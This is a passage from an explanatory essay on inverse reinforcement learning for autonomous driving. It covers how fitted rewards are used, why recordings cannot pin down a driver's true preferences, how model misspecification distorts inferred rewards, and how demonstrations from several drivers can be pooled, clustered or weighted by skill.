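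The researchers compared this system with the search on its own and with an older planner, DriveIRL, which applies the same kind of reward to a simpler list of candidates. They also tested DriveIRL with a filter that removes candidates likely to cause a collision. A safety driver could take over at any time.

| System | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|
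| Search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.40 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.05 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 2.42 |

Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL improved safety over DriveIRL by close to two orders of magnitude. That fits takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, of which TreeIRL had none and DriveIRL had one every 2.57 miles. For all safety takeovers, the improvement is about 12-fold. TreeIRL had only about 15 takeovers, however, and simulations of the moments when takeovers happened showed that many across the tests had not been needed to prevent a collision.

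The comparison suggests that much of the safety came from restricting the options the reward was used to rank. Adding the filter to DriveIRL made takeovers nearly five times rarer. In 134 simulated scenes where another vehicle cut in sharply, the filter reduced the share with a collision from 34% to 16%. TreeIRL had collisions in 19% of those scenes and the search alone in 31%, so the fitted reward helped too. On the road, the fitted reward mainly made driving smoother, with TreeIRL driving jerkily once every 13.42 miles and the search alone once every 2.83 miles.

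By the most direct measure, TreeIRL drove only slightly more like a person than the search alone did. Over 7,051 simulated scenes, its path was on average 3.75 metres from the human driver's, compared with 3.82 for the search alone and 3.53 for DriveIRL.

The search also has its own reward, with weights that the engineers set by hand for collisions, clearance, speed and comfort. The expert drivers' preferences therefore affect only the choice among candidates that already score well on the engineers' reward. This division is sensible for safety, but the car's driving then reflects the engineers' trade-offs as well as the drivers'.

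### Sampling from the model or maximising the reward

Once an engineer has fitted a reward, a car can use it to imitate the demonstrator by either drawing each manoeuvre at random from the fitted probabilities or always choosing the one with the highest reward. Behind the slow lorry, a car that drew at random would squeeze through 10% of the time, as the driver did. A car that maximised the reward would always stay behind, although the driver did so only half the time. Huang and colleagues mention both options for choosing a plan.

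Small fitting errors can completely change a maximising car's behaviour, because it always takes the option with the highest reward, however small the margin. The fitted rewards for staying behind and for the wide-gap overtake differ by only 0.22. If the weight on delay were −0.39 instead of −0.313, the overtake would score slightly higher, and the car would switch from never overtaking to overtaking every time. With the same change, a sampling car would stay behind 43% of the time instead of 50%, and squeeze through 14% of the time instead of 10%.

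To predict other drivers, an engineer needs the probability of each manoeuvre, including the unlikely ones. A car in the next lane that planned only for the most probable manoeuvre would be unprepared each time the driver squeezed through. Over 20 encounters, the chance that she does so at least once is 88%. A few random samples aren't enough either, since six would miss this manoeuvre 53% of the time.

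*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a maximum-entropy model in this way to forecast other vehicles' movements. It draws 600 rough plans from the model, turns each into a trajectory and groups the trajectories into six or ten forecasts, depending on the dataset. On nuScenes, a public set of urban driving records, the best of its top five forecasts was on average 0.86 metres from the vehicle's actual path, compared with 1.02 metres for the closest competitor listed. On another dataset, Argoverse, all six forecasts ended more than 2 metres from the true end point in 12.0% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the best competing single model.

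A second network, trained by supervised learning, turns the sampled plans into trajectories, so these scores don't isolate the contribution of IRL. Pei and colleagues also marked part of a road as closed in recorded scenes. Their forecasts changed to avoid the closed area, while those of a supervised model did not. IRL is supposed to allow this kind of adaptation, but they show it only in selected examples.

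Sampling also suits simulated traffic, where some drivers should squeeze through if some real drivers do. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates varied, human-like test traffic, fits its rewards by maximum entropy.

Maximising the reward usually makes more sense for controlling a car than sampling from the fitted model. If the driver's tight squeezes were mistakes, a passenger gains nothing from a car that repeats them at random. Similarly, someone asking for directions wants a good route rather than a random choice among the routes people take. Google's researchers store a reward for each road segment and search for the route with the highest total, which is also the most probable single route under maximum entropy.

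The most probable trajectory may not belong to the driver's most common manoeuvre. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to one trajectory that stays behind the vehicle ahead, and 20% to each of three slightly different trajectories that overtake it. A car that maximises the fitted reward takes the most probable trajectory and stays behind, although the model predicts that the driver will overtake 60% of the time. An engineer who wants the car to follow the driver's most common choice has to group the trajectories by manoeuvre first.

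If an engineer does want a car to vary its driving, the car must draw once per manoeuvre and keep to the result. If it drew again every second while following the lorry, it would have a 65% chance of choosing to squeeze through at least once in ten seconds, far more often than the driver did.

Neither sampling nor maximising works well if the driver squeezes through only when she is late for her ferry, because the features don't include whether she is late. A sampling car will squeeze through on days when nobody is in a hurry, and a maximising car won't even when she is about to miss the ferry.

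## Checking whether the reward is what the driver wanted

Suppose a driver squeezes past lorries only when she is late for a ferry. A model that leaves out the ferry can still predict how often she does this, even if its reward wrongly includes a mild preference for it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the first claim in the demonstrator assumption, that driving reveals what the driver prefers.

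Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used only for imitation need not match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. A mismatched reward does harm when an engineer uses it to decide which of the driver's habits are mistakes, or to choose for her in situations the recordings don't cover.

### Rewards that recordings cannot separate

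The lorry driver's choices determine only the product of her weights and the rationality parameter, β. Doubling both weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so more recordings would not separate the weights from β. The scale of the weights matters once an engineer adds a term of fixed size to the reward. A collision penalty of −10, for example, counts for half as much relative to the doubled weights.

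*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, points out that adding a constant to the reward for every second is safe only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If it isn't, a bonus of 1 per second favours a slower route home.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) is any number chosen for each situation s. If γ is 1 and Φ is 5 in the overtaking lane and 0 elsewhere, the driver gains 5 on entering the lane and loses 5 on leaving it, so the additions cancel on any drive that starts and ends in the slow lane. In general, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total rewards of trajectories with the same start and end change by the same amount. The best trajectory therefore stays the best, and the maximum-entropy probabilities don't change. Yet if the original reward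 described a driver with no feelings about lanes, the shaped reward would describe one who loves entering the overtaking lane and hates leaving it.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how much freedom an engineer has in choosing a reward that explains the observed driving. For a maximum-causal-entropy driver, the engineer can assign any value to each situation at each time step before the end, and exactly one reward will produce the observed policy with those values. Restricting the reward to a short list of features removes most of this freedom, but only because the engineer has assumed that nothing else matters to the driver.

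The difference appears when conditions change. Suppose an engineer plans with the lane-bonus reward but sets γ to 0.9 per second instead of 1. The 5 gained on entering the lane counts in full, but the 5 lost on leaving ten seconds later counts as only 1.7. The car now gains a net 3.3 for visiting the overtaking lane, so it may pull out when there is nothing to overtake.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to reduce this problem. A researcher who already knows a policy with an expected reward of zero in every situation can identify the reward exactly. For a car, the researcher might assume, by convention, that holding lane and speed always has zero reward. Researchers can also record the same person in several environments. The review cites a 2022 proof that the learned reward then transfers, even if it is not fully identified, provided the effects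 of actions differ enough between the environments. For example, researchers could record a driver on dry roads and on ice.

### Three drivers who drive identically

These results all assume that the driver is pursuing her reward, well or badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. A pair fits if applying the planner to the reward gives the observed policy. For simplicity, they assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

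Suppose a driver always overtakes with a wide gap. At least three pairs fit:

- She wants R, which penalises delay and closeness, and she chooses well.
- She wants −R, so she likes delay and tight gaps, but always picks the option that is worst for her.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

In the maximum-entropy model, an anti-rational driver has a negative β. If β is −1 and the fitted weights change from −0.313 and −1.163 to +0.313 and +1.163, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities as for the original lorry driver. Engineers assume that β is positive, so IRL programs don't return this answer.

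Any reward fits any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward it cannot rule out makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward does not identify what the driver wanted, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and this step takes only a short piece of code, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. The fixed rule with an empty reward is barely longer than the policy, which puts it among the simplest pairs. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

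A sensible account of a driver has to specify what she likes and how much she misjudges speeds depending on the light and how tired she is, so it is probably longer than the fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, and their formal results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a standard they leave partly to intuition. Watching her in more situations would not help, because the competing accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

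### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

The argument is convincing against a learner with no prior view of how people err, but engineers don't have to build such a learner. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and often agree. They conclude that people must share beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

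One or two assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd cases. Assuming that drivers seldom want to crash eliminates the anti-rational driver. The method for personal mobility vehicles that forbids negative weights on costs has a similar assumption built in.

These assumptions help less with an ordinary 15-metre gap, which the driver might have preferred or misjudged. Neither reading makes the driver seem absurd, and observers may well disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person over time. The theorem therefore matters most in cases like this, where an engineer would especially like to rely on the data.

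Engineers could also try to learn how people err. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties, according to a review in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For driving, engineers would need some recordings in which the goal is already known. They might ask people to park within 20 centimetres of a kerb, measure their errors, and assume that people make similar errors in traffic.

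A person's reasoning is another source of evidence about what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite rewards. Someone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or his manner could tell which she wanted, provided they knew what each step in her head represented.

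Eye tracking offers a modest version of this for drivers. If a driver never looked in her mirror before pulling out, she probably did not choose the 15-metre gap behind her. This still assumes that people don't choose gaps they haven't seen, but few would dispute that.

The driver's own explanation also helps, although formally it is just more behaviour to interpret. An observer who accepts "I didn't see him" assumes that she is honest and remembers correctly.

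### A sleeping child, a misjudged gap and a slip

Misspecification means the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe models that are wrong about the actions available to a person, the information she has or her long-term plans.

A missing feature can reverse the sign of a preference. Suppose a driver can stay behind a lorry, which costs 6 seconds, or overtake, which costs none. When she is alone she stays 30% of the time. When her child is asleep in the back she stays 90% of the time, to avoid waking him. Half her trips are of each kind, so she stays 60% of the time overall. If delay is the only feature, the fitted weight is

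ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 6 = +0.068 per second

and she appears to enjoy being slow. If the engineer adds a feature for staying put while a child is asleep, its weight is 3.04 and the weight on delay becomes −0.141. Without that feature, a car would dawdle for her on the way to work. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives a similar case, in which a model infers that someone prefers to stay at home when in fact they have childcare duties.

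A false belief is harder to fix, because no sensor records it. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes full knowledge, IRL infers that the person wanted a walk. The lorry driver who misjudged the 15-metre gap also acted on a false belief. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) proposes a way to infer people's beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. For example, a driver new to a heavy van may brake late because she expects it to stop like her own car.

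The model may also include choices the driver didn't have. A van with a speed limiter can't overtake a lorry doing 100 km/h, however impatient its driver is. If the engineer doesn't know about the limiter, IRL will infer that the driver is patient.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of procrastination in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a standard model with random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to immediate costs, never did. A driver who puts off moving into the exit lane until the last 200 metres might similarly seem not to mind missing the exit.

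Maximum entropy is meant to handle slips, but it assumes that people make mistakes less often when the mistakes lose more reward. Suppose a driver has a lapse of attention on 1% of occasions, whatever is at stake, and each lapse causes a near miss. If the only alternative is a safe manoeuvre with a reward of 0, the fitted reward for a near miss is −ln(99), or about −4.6. With a penalty of 0.313 per second of delay, this implies that she would accept a near miss to save 15 seconds. She may hate near misses a thousand times more than that, but the fitted reward would be the same because her dislike doesn't affect how often her attention lapses. A better model would include a fixed chance of a lapse that doesn't depend on the reward.

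### Which errors in the model are harmless

In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions leave the learned reward usable. Assuming unlimited data, they require the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, or at least to have the same best policies.

If the engineer assumes that the driver is optimal, any error in that assumption is harmful. Under maximum causal entropy, the ranking is still correct if the engineer has the wrong weight on randomness, which plays the role of 1/β, but no other error is safe. The same is true of the ranking under Boltzmann rationality, the action-by-action model. Boltzmann rationality also recovers the right best policies from any driver who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A driver who usually misjudges the gap fails that condition.

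Neither guarantee holds under any of these models if the engineer assumes the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong effects of actions. Skalse and Abate find the result for γ surprising, since researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily. But the guarantees are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct ranking, though they do not analyse this case. Their 2024 article cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behaviour models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

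The tolerance for a wrong β also requires that the weights are free to rescale. Suppose instead that an engineer is choosing between two rewards of fixed size, one that makes waiting better by 1 and one that makes overtaking better by 1. If the driver overtakes once, the odds shift towards the second reward by a factor of exp(β), which is 148 when β is 5 and 1.6 when β is 0.5. When β is 5, a single mistaken overtake nearly decides the choice. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell says that assuming people are more rational extracts more information from their behaviour, but overestimating their rationality can lead to quite bad results, so he suggests leaning towards underestimating it.

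A single β also assumes that the driver attends equally to every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If the lorry driver attends to closeness only half as reliably as to delay, her true weight on closeness is −2.326 and a unit of closeness is worth 7.4 seconds to her, not 3.7. If she does not attend to a feature at all while demonstrating, the recordings contain no information about its weight, so she might be indifferent to it or care about it a great deal.

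### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Most IRL programs return one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the engineer uses it as if it were the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

Suppose a driver's reward falls by 1 for each second of delay, and the evidence shows only that it falls by between 0.5 and 6 for each unit of closeness. The table shows how much less reward she gets from each of the earlier lorry manoeuvres than from the one that is best for her.

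| Manoeuvre | Loss if closeness costs 0.5 | Loss if closeness costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 4.5 | 0 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 2 | 3 |
| Squeeze through | 0 | 12 |

A program that happened to return 0.5 would squeeze through and risk a loss of 12. The wide-gap overtake can lose at most 3, so the worst-case rule selects it, although it is not the best choice at either end of the range. If a loss of 3 is still too much to risk, the engineer knows she needs more evidence before the car drives.

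In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) think that rule may be too conservative and prefer to plan with the average of the rewards that fit. In the example, if every cost between 0.5 and 6 is equally likely, the average is 3.25 and the car should stay behind the lorry, so the two rules disagree on the same evidence.

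Averaging requires deciding how much each reward should count. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely favours some policies, because those policies are optimal under more of the rewards. They derive weightings that treat policies equally and test the result in numerical simulations. Treating policies equally is debatable for a car, since most possible ways of driving lead to a crash.

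Another option is to prefer rewards with a simple structure. The title of *Efficient Reward Identification* refers to sparsity and rank priors. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so favouring sparsity could remove the mistakenly inferred preference for the overtaking lane. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity doesn't apply here because the behaviour model is already fixed, but for the same reason this approach can't correct a mistake in that model.

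*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that recovers a unique reward once the researcher fixes a normalisation. The paper states that if people don't behave as the model assumes, this reward is still well defined but may not be the one they are pursuing.

### Learning from ranked drives

If a driver keeps falling short of what she wants, matching her average reproduces the shortfall. Ranked demonstrations offer a way round this. T-REX, a method from 2019, trains a reward to agree with a ranking of whole trajectories. For two drives with total rewards G₁ and G₂, the model's probability that someone ranks the first higher is

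exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

and training adjusts the reward to make the actual rankings probable. A stricter version, which Lazzati and Metelli include among their types of feedback, simply rules out any reward that gives the worse drive a higher total.

Suppose a learner merges three times, leaving gaps of 10, 15 and 20 metres, and her instructor ranks the merges in that order from worst to best. Feature matching would train a car to leave 15 metres on average. A reward fitted to the ranking can increase with the gap, so a car that maximises it may leave 30 metres and merge better than the learner did in any of her three attempts.

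However, the ranking doesn't show how large a gap is enough, so the same reward might make the car wait for a gap of 300 metres. To prevent this, the instructor needs a recording of an over-cautious merge to rank below the others. Rankings are therefore most useful when the recordings include errors of both too much caution and too little.

The instructor must recognise better driving when she sees it, including when one drive is smoother and another leaves more room, but she doesn't need to state any weights or merge perfectly herself. The reward will reflect her idea of a good merge, so it matches what the learner was trying to do only if the learner shares that idea or does the ranking herself. Even then, a learner who thought the 15-metre gap was 40 metres needs to see the measured distance before she ranks that drive.

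Having experts rank drives is expensive. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an engineer with a few drives by an expert and many by other people. She can't assess the quality of the other drives unless an expert evaluates them. D-REX, a successor to T-REX, avoids human ranking by cloning the demonstrator, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assuming that noisier drives are worse. This can separate deliberate control from random error, but it can't expose a habit. If a driver always tailgates, D-REX will rank her steady tailgating above a noisier version of it.

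*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares demonstrators instead of single drives. It starts with all the rewards consistent with several imperfect demonstrators, then excludes those that don't separate the better demonstrators from the worse ones. It can also penalise rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. For driving, this penalty has a drawback as well as benefits, since the better action may be one that none of the drivers took.

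### Four checks on a fitted reward

An engineer can first refit the reward with a different value of the rationality parameter β, using the same value for every feature. The weights should all scale by the same factor, leaving the exchange rate of 3.7 seconds per unit of closeness unchanged. If the rate changes, something else is affecting it, perhaps the penalty that keeps the weights finite. She can then give each feature its own β and add a fixed chance of lapses. If the exchange rate ranges from 3.7 to 7.4 across assumptions that seem plausible, she should report the range.

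**The engineer should refit the reward with features removed and added.** If a weight changes sign when she adds a plausible feature, as the lorry driver's weight on delay did when closeness was added, she shouldn't yet call it a preference. She should also vary the list of possible trajectories, because near-duplicates can shift the exchange rate between features. Neither test can reveal an influence that nobody recorded.

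The engineer should test the model's predictions on whole types of situation held back from training, as well as on random trips. In the example of the sleeping child, the model that uses only delay predicts that the driver stays behind the lorry 60% of the time, which matches a random sample of her trips. When she drives alone, the true figure is 30%, so testing on those trips separately reveals the mistake.

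Overall accuracy can favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the correct goal could score lower because of small errors. They suggest paying particular attention to predictions closely tied to the reward, which for a driver might include what she does when a safe shortcut appears. Getting these predictions right still doesn't prove that she values what she does. They give the example of a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances without valuing it, and some habitual speeding may be similar.

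One way to check the reward is to ask the driver. Merker and colleagues have a robot choose its questions by looking at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Little variation suggests that the person was controlling the feature, while a lot suggests that they either didn't care about it or weren't paying attention to it. When a feature varies a lot, the robot names it, for example the distance to a laptop on the table, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a simulation and a user study with a robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than asking random questions or just collecting more demonstrations. These tests didn't involve driving, and extra demonstrations are harder to arrange on a motorway than at a table.

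The engineer could replay the moment when the driver pulled out and ask how much room she thought she had, whether she would do it again, and whether anything else was on her mind. Her answers could reveal a false belief, a slip or a concern about a ferry, none of which the recording shows. But she may be wrong about her own driving. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. The engineer can vary the order and, if an answer changes with it, leave that answer out of the fit.

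## Combining demonstrations from several drivers

The recordings used to train a car usually come from several people, who may want different things. An engineer can fit a separate reward for each driver, a single reward for everyone, or one for each group of similar drivers. She can also use everyone's recordings but give more weight to those of skilled drivers.

### One reward per driver

To fit an individual reward, the engineer runs maximum-entropy IRL on the car owner's recordings and installs the result in that car. This favours the owner. The engineer has to know which recordings are the owner's and have enough of them to cover the situations in which the owner's preferences show.

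Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard took this approach in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), where users show the car the style they want by driving it themselves. The program represents a trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It fits the weights by matching features as usual, but uses the best curve for the current weights in place of all the trajectories the user might have taken, so it never has to compute Z.

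This shortcut suits a driver who does much the same thing each time, but not one who switches between manoeuvres. Suppose driver A stays behind the slow lorry 69% of the time, overtakes with a wide gap 28% of the time and squeezes through 3% of the time. She averages 5.0 seconds of delay and 0.36 units of closeness. None of the three manoeuvres matches those averages, so the weights never converge.

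*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) raises a similar objection to relying on a single best trajectory. It instead estimates Z from a list of candidate trajectories that combine 11 target speeds with up to three lanes.

They tested personal and shared rewards on a public record of morning traffic along 640 metres of US Highway 101. For each of 100 vehicles, they fitted a personal reward to 35 five-second clips and tested it on 15 others. They fitted the shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. Both kinds of reward used the same eight features, which covered speed, comfort, the risk in front and behind, collisions, and how much the driver made other people brake.

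The prediction error was the distance between the vehicle's position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories. It averaged 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Standard hand-written rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, though they produced only one trajectory, while the learned rewards produced three. Most drivers gave high weight to avoiding risk in front and behind, but they differed more over speed, comfort and making others brake.

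In that test, the model used the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles. When it forecast those paths instead, the error rose to 2.32 metres with personal rewards and 2.72 metres with the shared reward, reducing the advantage of personal rewards by about a third.

The test may also overstate how well the personal rewards perform. Each vehicle took only 50 to 70 seconds to pass through the recorded stretch, so 50 five-second clips from it must overlap heavily. Each personal reward was therefore tested largely on moments that were also in its training data. That minute may also not be typical of the driver, who might have been late for work. A fairer test would use the same driver's recordings from another day.

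### One reward for everyone

Pooling puts everyone's recordings into one dataset and fits a single reward, as Ziebart and colleagues did for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. It needs no information about who drove, and it gives the most influence to whoever supplied the most recordings.

Suppose driver A has weights of −0.2 per second of delay and −1.5 per unit of closeness. Driver B is more impatient, with weights of −1.0 and −0.5. The engineer has equal numbers of recordings from each.

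| Manoeuvre | Delay (seconds) | Closeness | Driver A | Driver B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 6 | 0 | 69% | 1% | 35% |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Squeeze through | 0 | 3 | 3% | 87% | 45% |

The reward that best fits the pooled shares has weights of about +0.65 and +1.37. It reproduces the shares exactly, but its positive weights imply that people like delay and closeness, which both drivers dislike.

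The error comes from how seldom anyone takes the wide gap. Its closeness is 1, while tossing a coin between staying and squeezing through would give the same average delay and an average closeness of 1.5. Someone who dislikes closeness should therefore prefer the wide gap to the coin toss. With these three manoeuvres, the fitted weight on closeness is

ln(share staying × share squeezing / share taking the wide gap²)

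which for the pooled shares is ln(0.35 × 0.45 / 0.20²) = 1.37. For each driver alone it is negative. Pooling two people with opposite habits makes the compromise look unpopular.

Pooling drivers' recordings can rank the options differently from averaging their rewards. A car that maximised the pooled reward would squeeze through and rank the wide gap last. Averaging the two drivers' rewards puts the wide gap first at −2.8, followed by squeezing through at −3.0 and staying at −3.6.

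The option with the highest pooled reward can even be the one that every driver likes least. Suppose the car could also wait for six seconds and then squeeze through anyway. Both drivers would find this the worst of the four options, with a reward of −5.7 for A and −7.5 for B. Yet its pooled reward is +8.0, the highest of the four.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a general version of this failure. They use social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, to survey how developers train language models on many people's judgements. When each possible answer can have its own score, the standard method never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of features. One set of weights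 has to account for every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

In the lorry example, the engineer can correct the signs of the weights by adding the fourth manoeuvre to the list before fitting. Since the drivers almost never choose it, the weights become about −0.38 and −0.61. However, the model then predicts that people will take the wide gap 38% of the time, when they take it only 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues included many poor options in their candidate lists and fixed the collision weight at −10, which may help explain why their shared reward predicted reasonably well.

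### One reward per group of drivers

Clustering gives each group of similar drivers its own reward. The engineer can't fit a group's reward until she knows who belongs to it, and can't tell who belongs to it without the reward. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two problems. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied it to IRL in 2011, and Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the procedure:

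1. Choose the number of groups, and give each one a random reward and a random share of the recordings.
2. For each recording, work out the probability that it belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's share times the probability of the recording under the group's reward.
3. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Refit each group's reward, counting each recording in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.
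5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds.

Suppose the rewards are already close to those of A and B, and one driver stayed behind a lorry twice and overtook with a wide gap once. Her record is about 12,000 times as probable under A's reward as under B's, so step 2 assigns nearly all of it to A's group. Step 4 then fits each group's reward almost entirely to that group's own driving, and both rewards get negative weights on delay and closeness.

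This works only if the engineer can link several manoeuvres by the same driver. If every recording is a single anonymous manoeuvre, the pooled reward with two positive weights already reproduces the shares exactly, so a second group can't improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues report a similar limit for people's judgements, where one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types.

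Vroman's method groups trajectories rather than drivers, because the same driver might drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. An engineer who wants to group drivers has to treat all of each driver's recordings as one item.

She tested the method on a simulated highway, where one person drove in four styles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but was willing to leave the road, and the other two hit every car. The program sorted three recordings of each style into five groups. It was then given a new "Student" recording and had to drive in that style. Its driving fell 1.45 short of the "Student" policy's value with a single reward for all the recordings, and 0.32 short on average with clustering. But four of the other learning methods she used to fit the groups did worse than the single reward.

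For a new driver, Vroman's program averages the group rewards according to the probability that the driver belongs to each group. If half of all drivers are like A and half like B, someone who overtakes once with a wide gap is 70% likely to be like A. The averaged weights are −0.44 and −1.20, and the car takes the wide gap. Further recordings of the driver would move the weights towards one group or the other.

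Clustering favours people with common styles. There are few recordings of a rare style to fit, and if the engineer allows too few groups, the program merges that style into a larger group. EM can also settle on a grouping that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Other methods share part of the reward between drivers. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) combines a common reward for the task with a separate one for each strategy. Huang and colleagues' results suggest how this might suit driving: drivers would share a dislike of risk but weight speed and comfort differently. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds each person's reward from a few shared components. An engineer could then describe a new driver with a few numbers, which would take fewer recordings than fitting every weight separately.

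### Weighting drivers by estimated skill

An engineer can discard poor driving before training, but she may not know which drivers are good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the recordings themselves. Their method is a form of behavioural cloning and needs to know who made each recording, but it doesn't need ratings. It assumes that there is one best policy and that each person follows it imperfectly. For a choice among n actions, the probability that a person takes a given action is

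ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is the person's skill. Someone with a ρ of 1 follows the best policy exactly, and someone with a ρ of 0 acts at random. A computer fits the policy and everyone's ρ together. If ρ is 1 for everyone, the method becomes ordinary cloning.

Beliaev and colleagues tested their method of estimating demonstrators' skill on recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, the learned policy succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best cloning method. When trained on everyone's recordings, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. In chess endgames, the estimated skill of five groups of players matched the order of their ratings.

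Skill can also vary by situation. In a simulation with three tasks, each demonstrator was an expert at one and acted almost at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. A car might similarly learn motorway driving from one person and parking from another.

Chess ratings depend on who wins, so they are an independent check. Without such a check, ρ measures agreement with a policy that the computer estimated from the same people. If there are two drivers like A for every one like B, the best fit uses A's driving as the standard and gives B a skill close to zero, which means it treats B's choices as random, although B squeezes through 87% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the best fit uses B's driving as the standard because B is more consistent, and A's skill falls to about zero.

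The method is therefore more convincing for unsteady steering, where drivers have much the same aim and miss it in different directions, than for differences in taste. It also can't detect a bad habit that most drivers share. If 95% of drivers roll through stop signs, the 5% who stop will seem unskilled under this method.

According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), people who combine labels for training data commonly use majority voting, sometimes giving more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable. The paper contrasts treating annotators as voters with treating them purely as noisy sensors of an objective truth. Drivers resemble sensors when they judge whether a cyclist is in the blind spot, but are more like voters when they decide how long to wait behind a lorry.

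*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires someone to state each demonstrator's skill level in advance, as the most that their total reward can fall short of the best possible. It then keeps only the reward functions that fit those limits. This avoids a weakness of maximum-likelihood fitting, which tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't the best choice. A driving instructor could set the limits, and the car would then learn from her idea of skill.

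The method still assumes that all drivers share a single true reward. If the instructor rated both A and B as nearly perfect, staying and squeezing through would have to score about the same, even though neither driver values them equally.

### Counting kilometres or counting people

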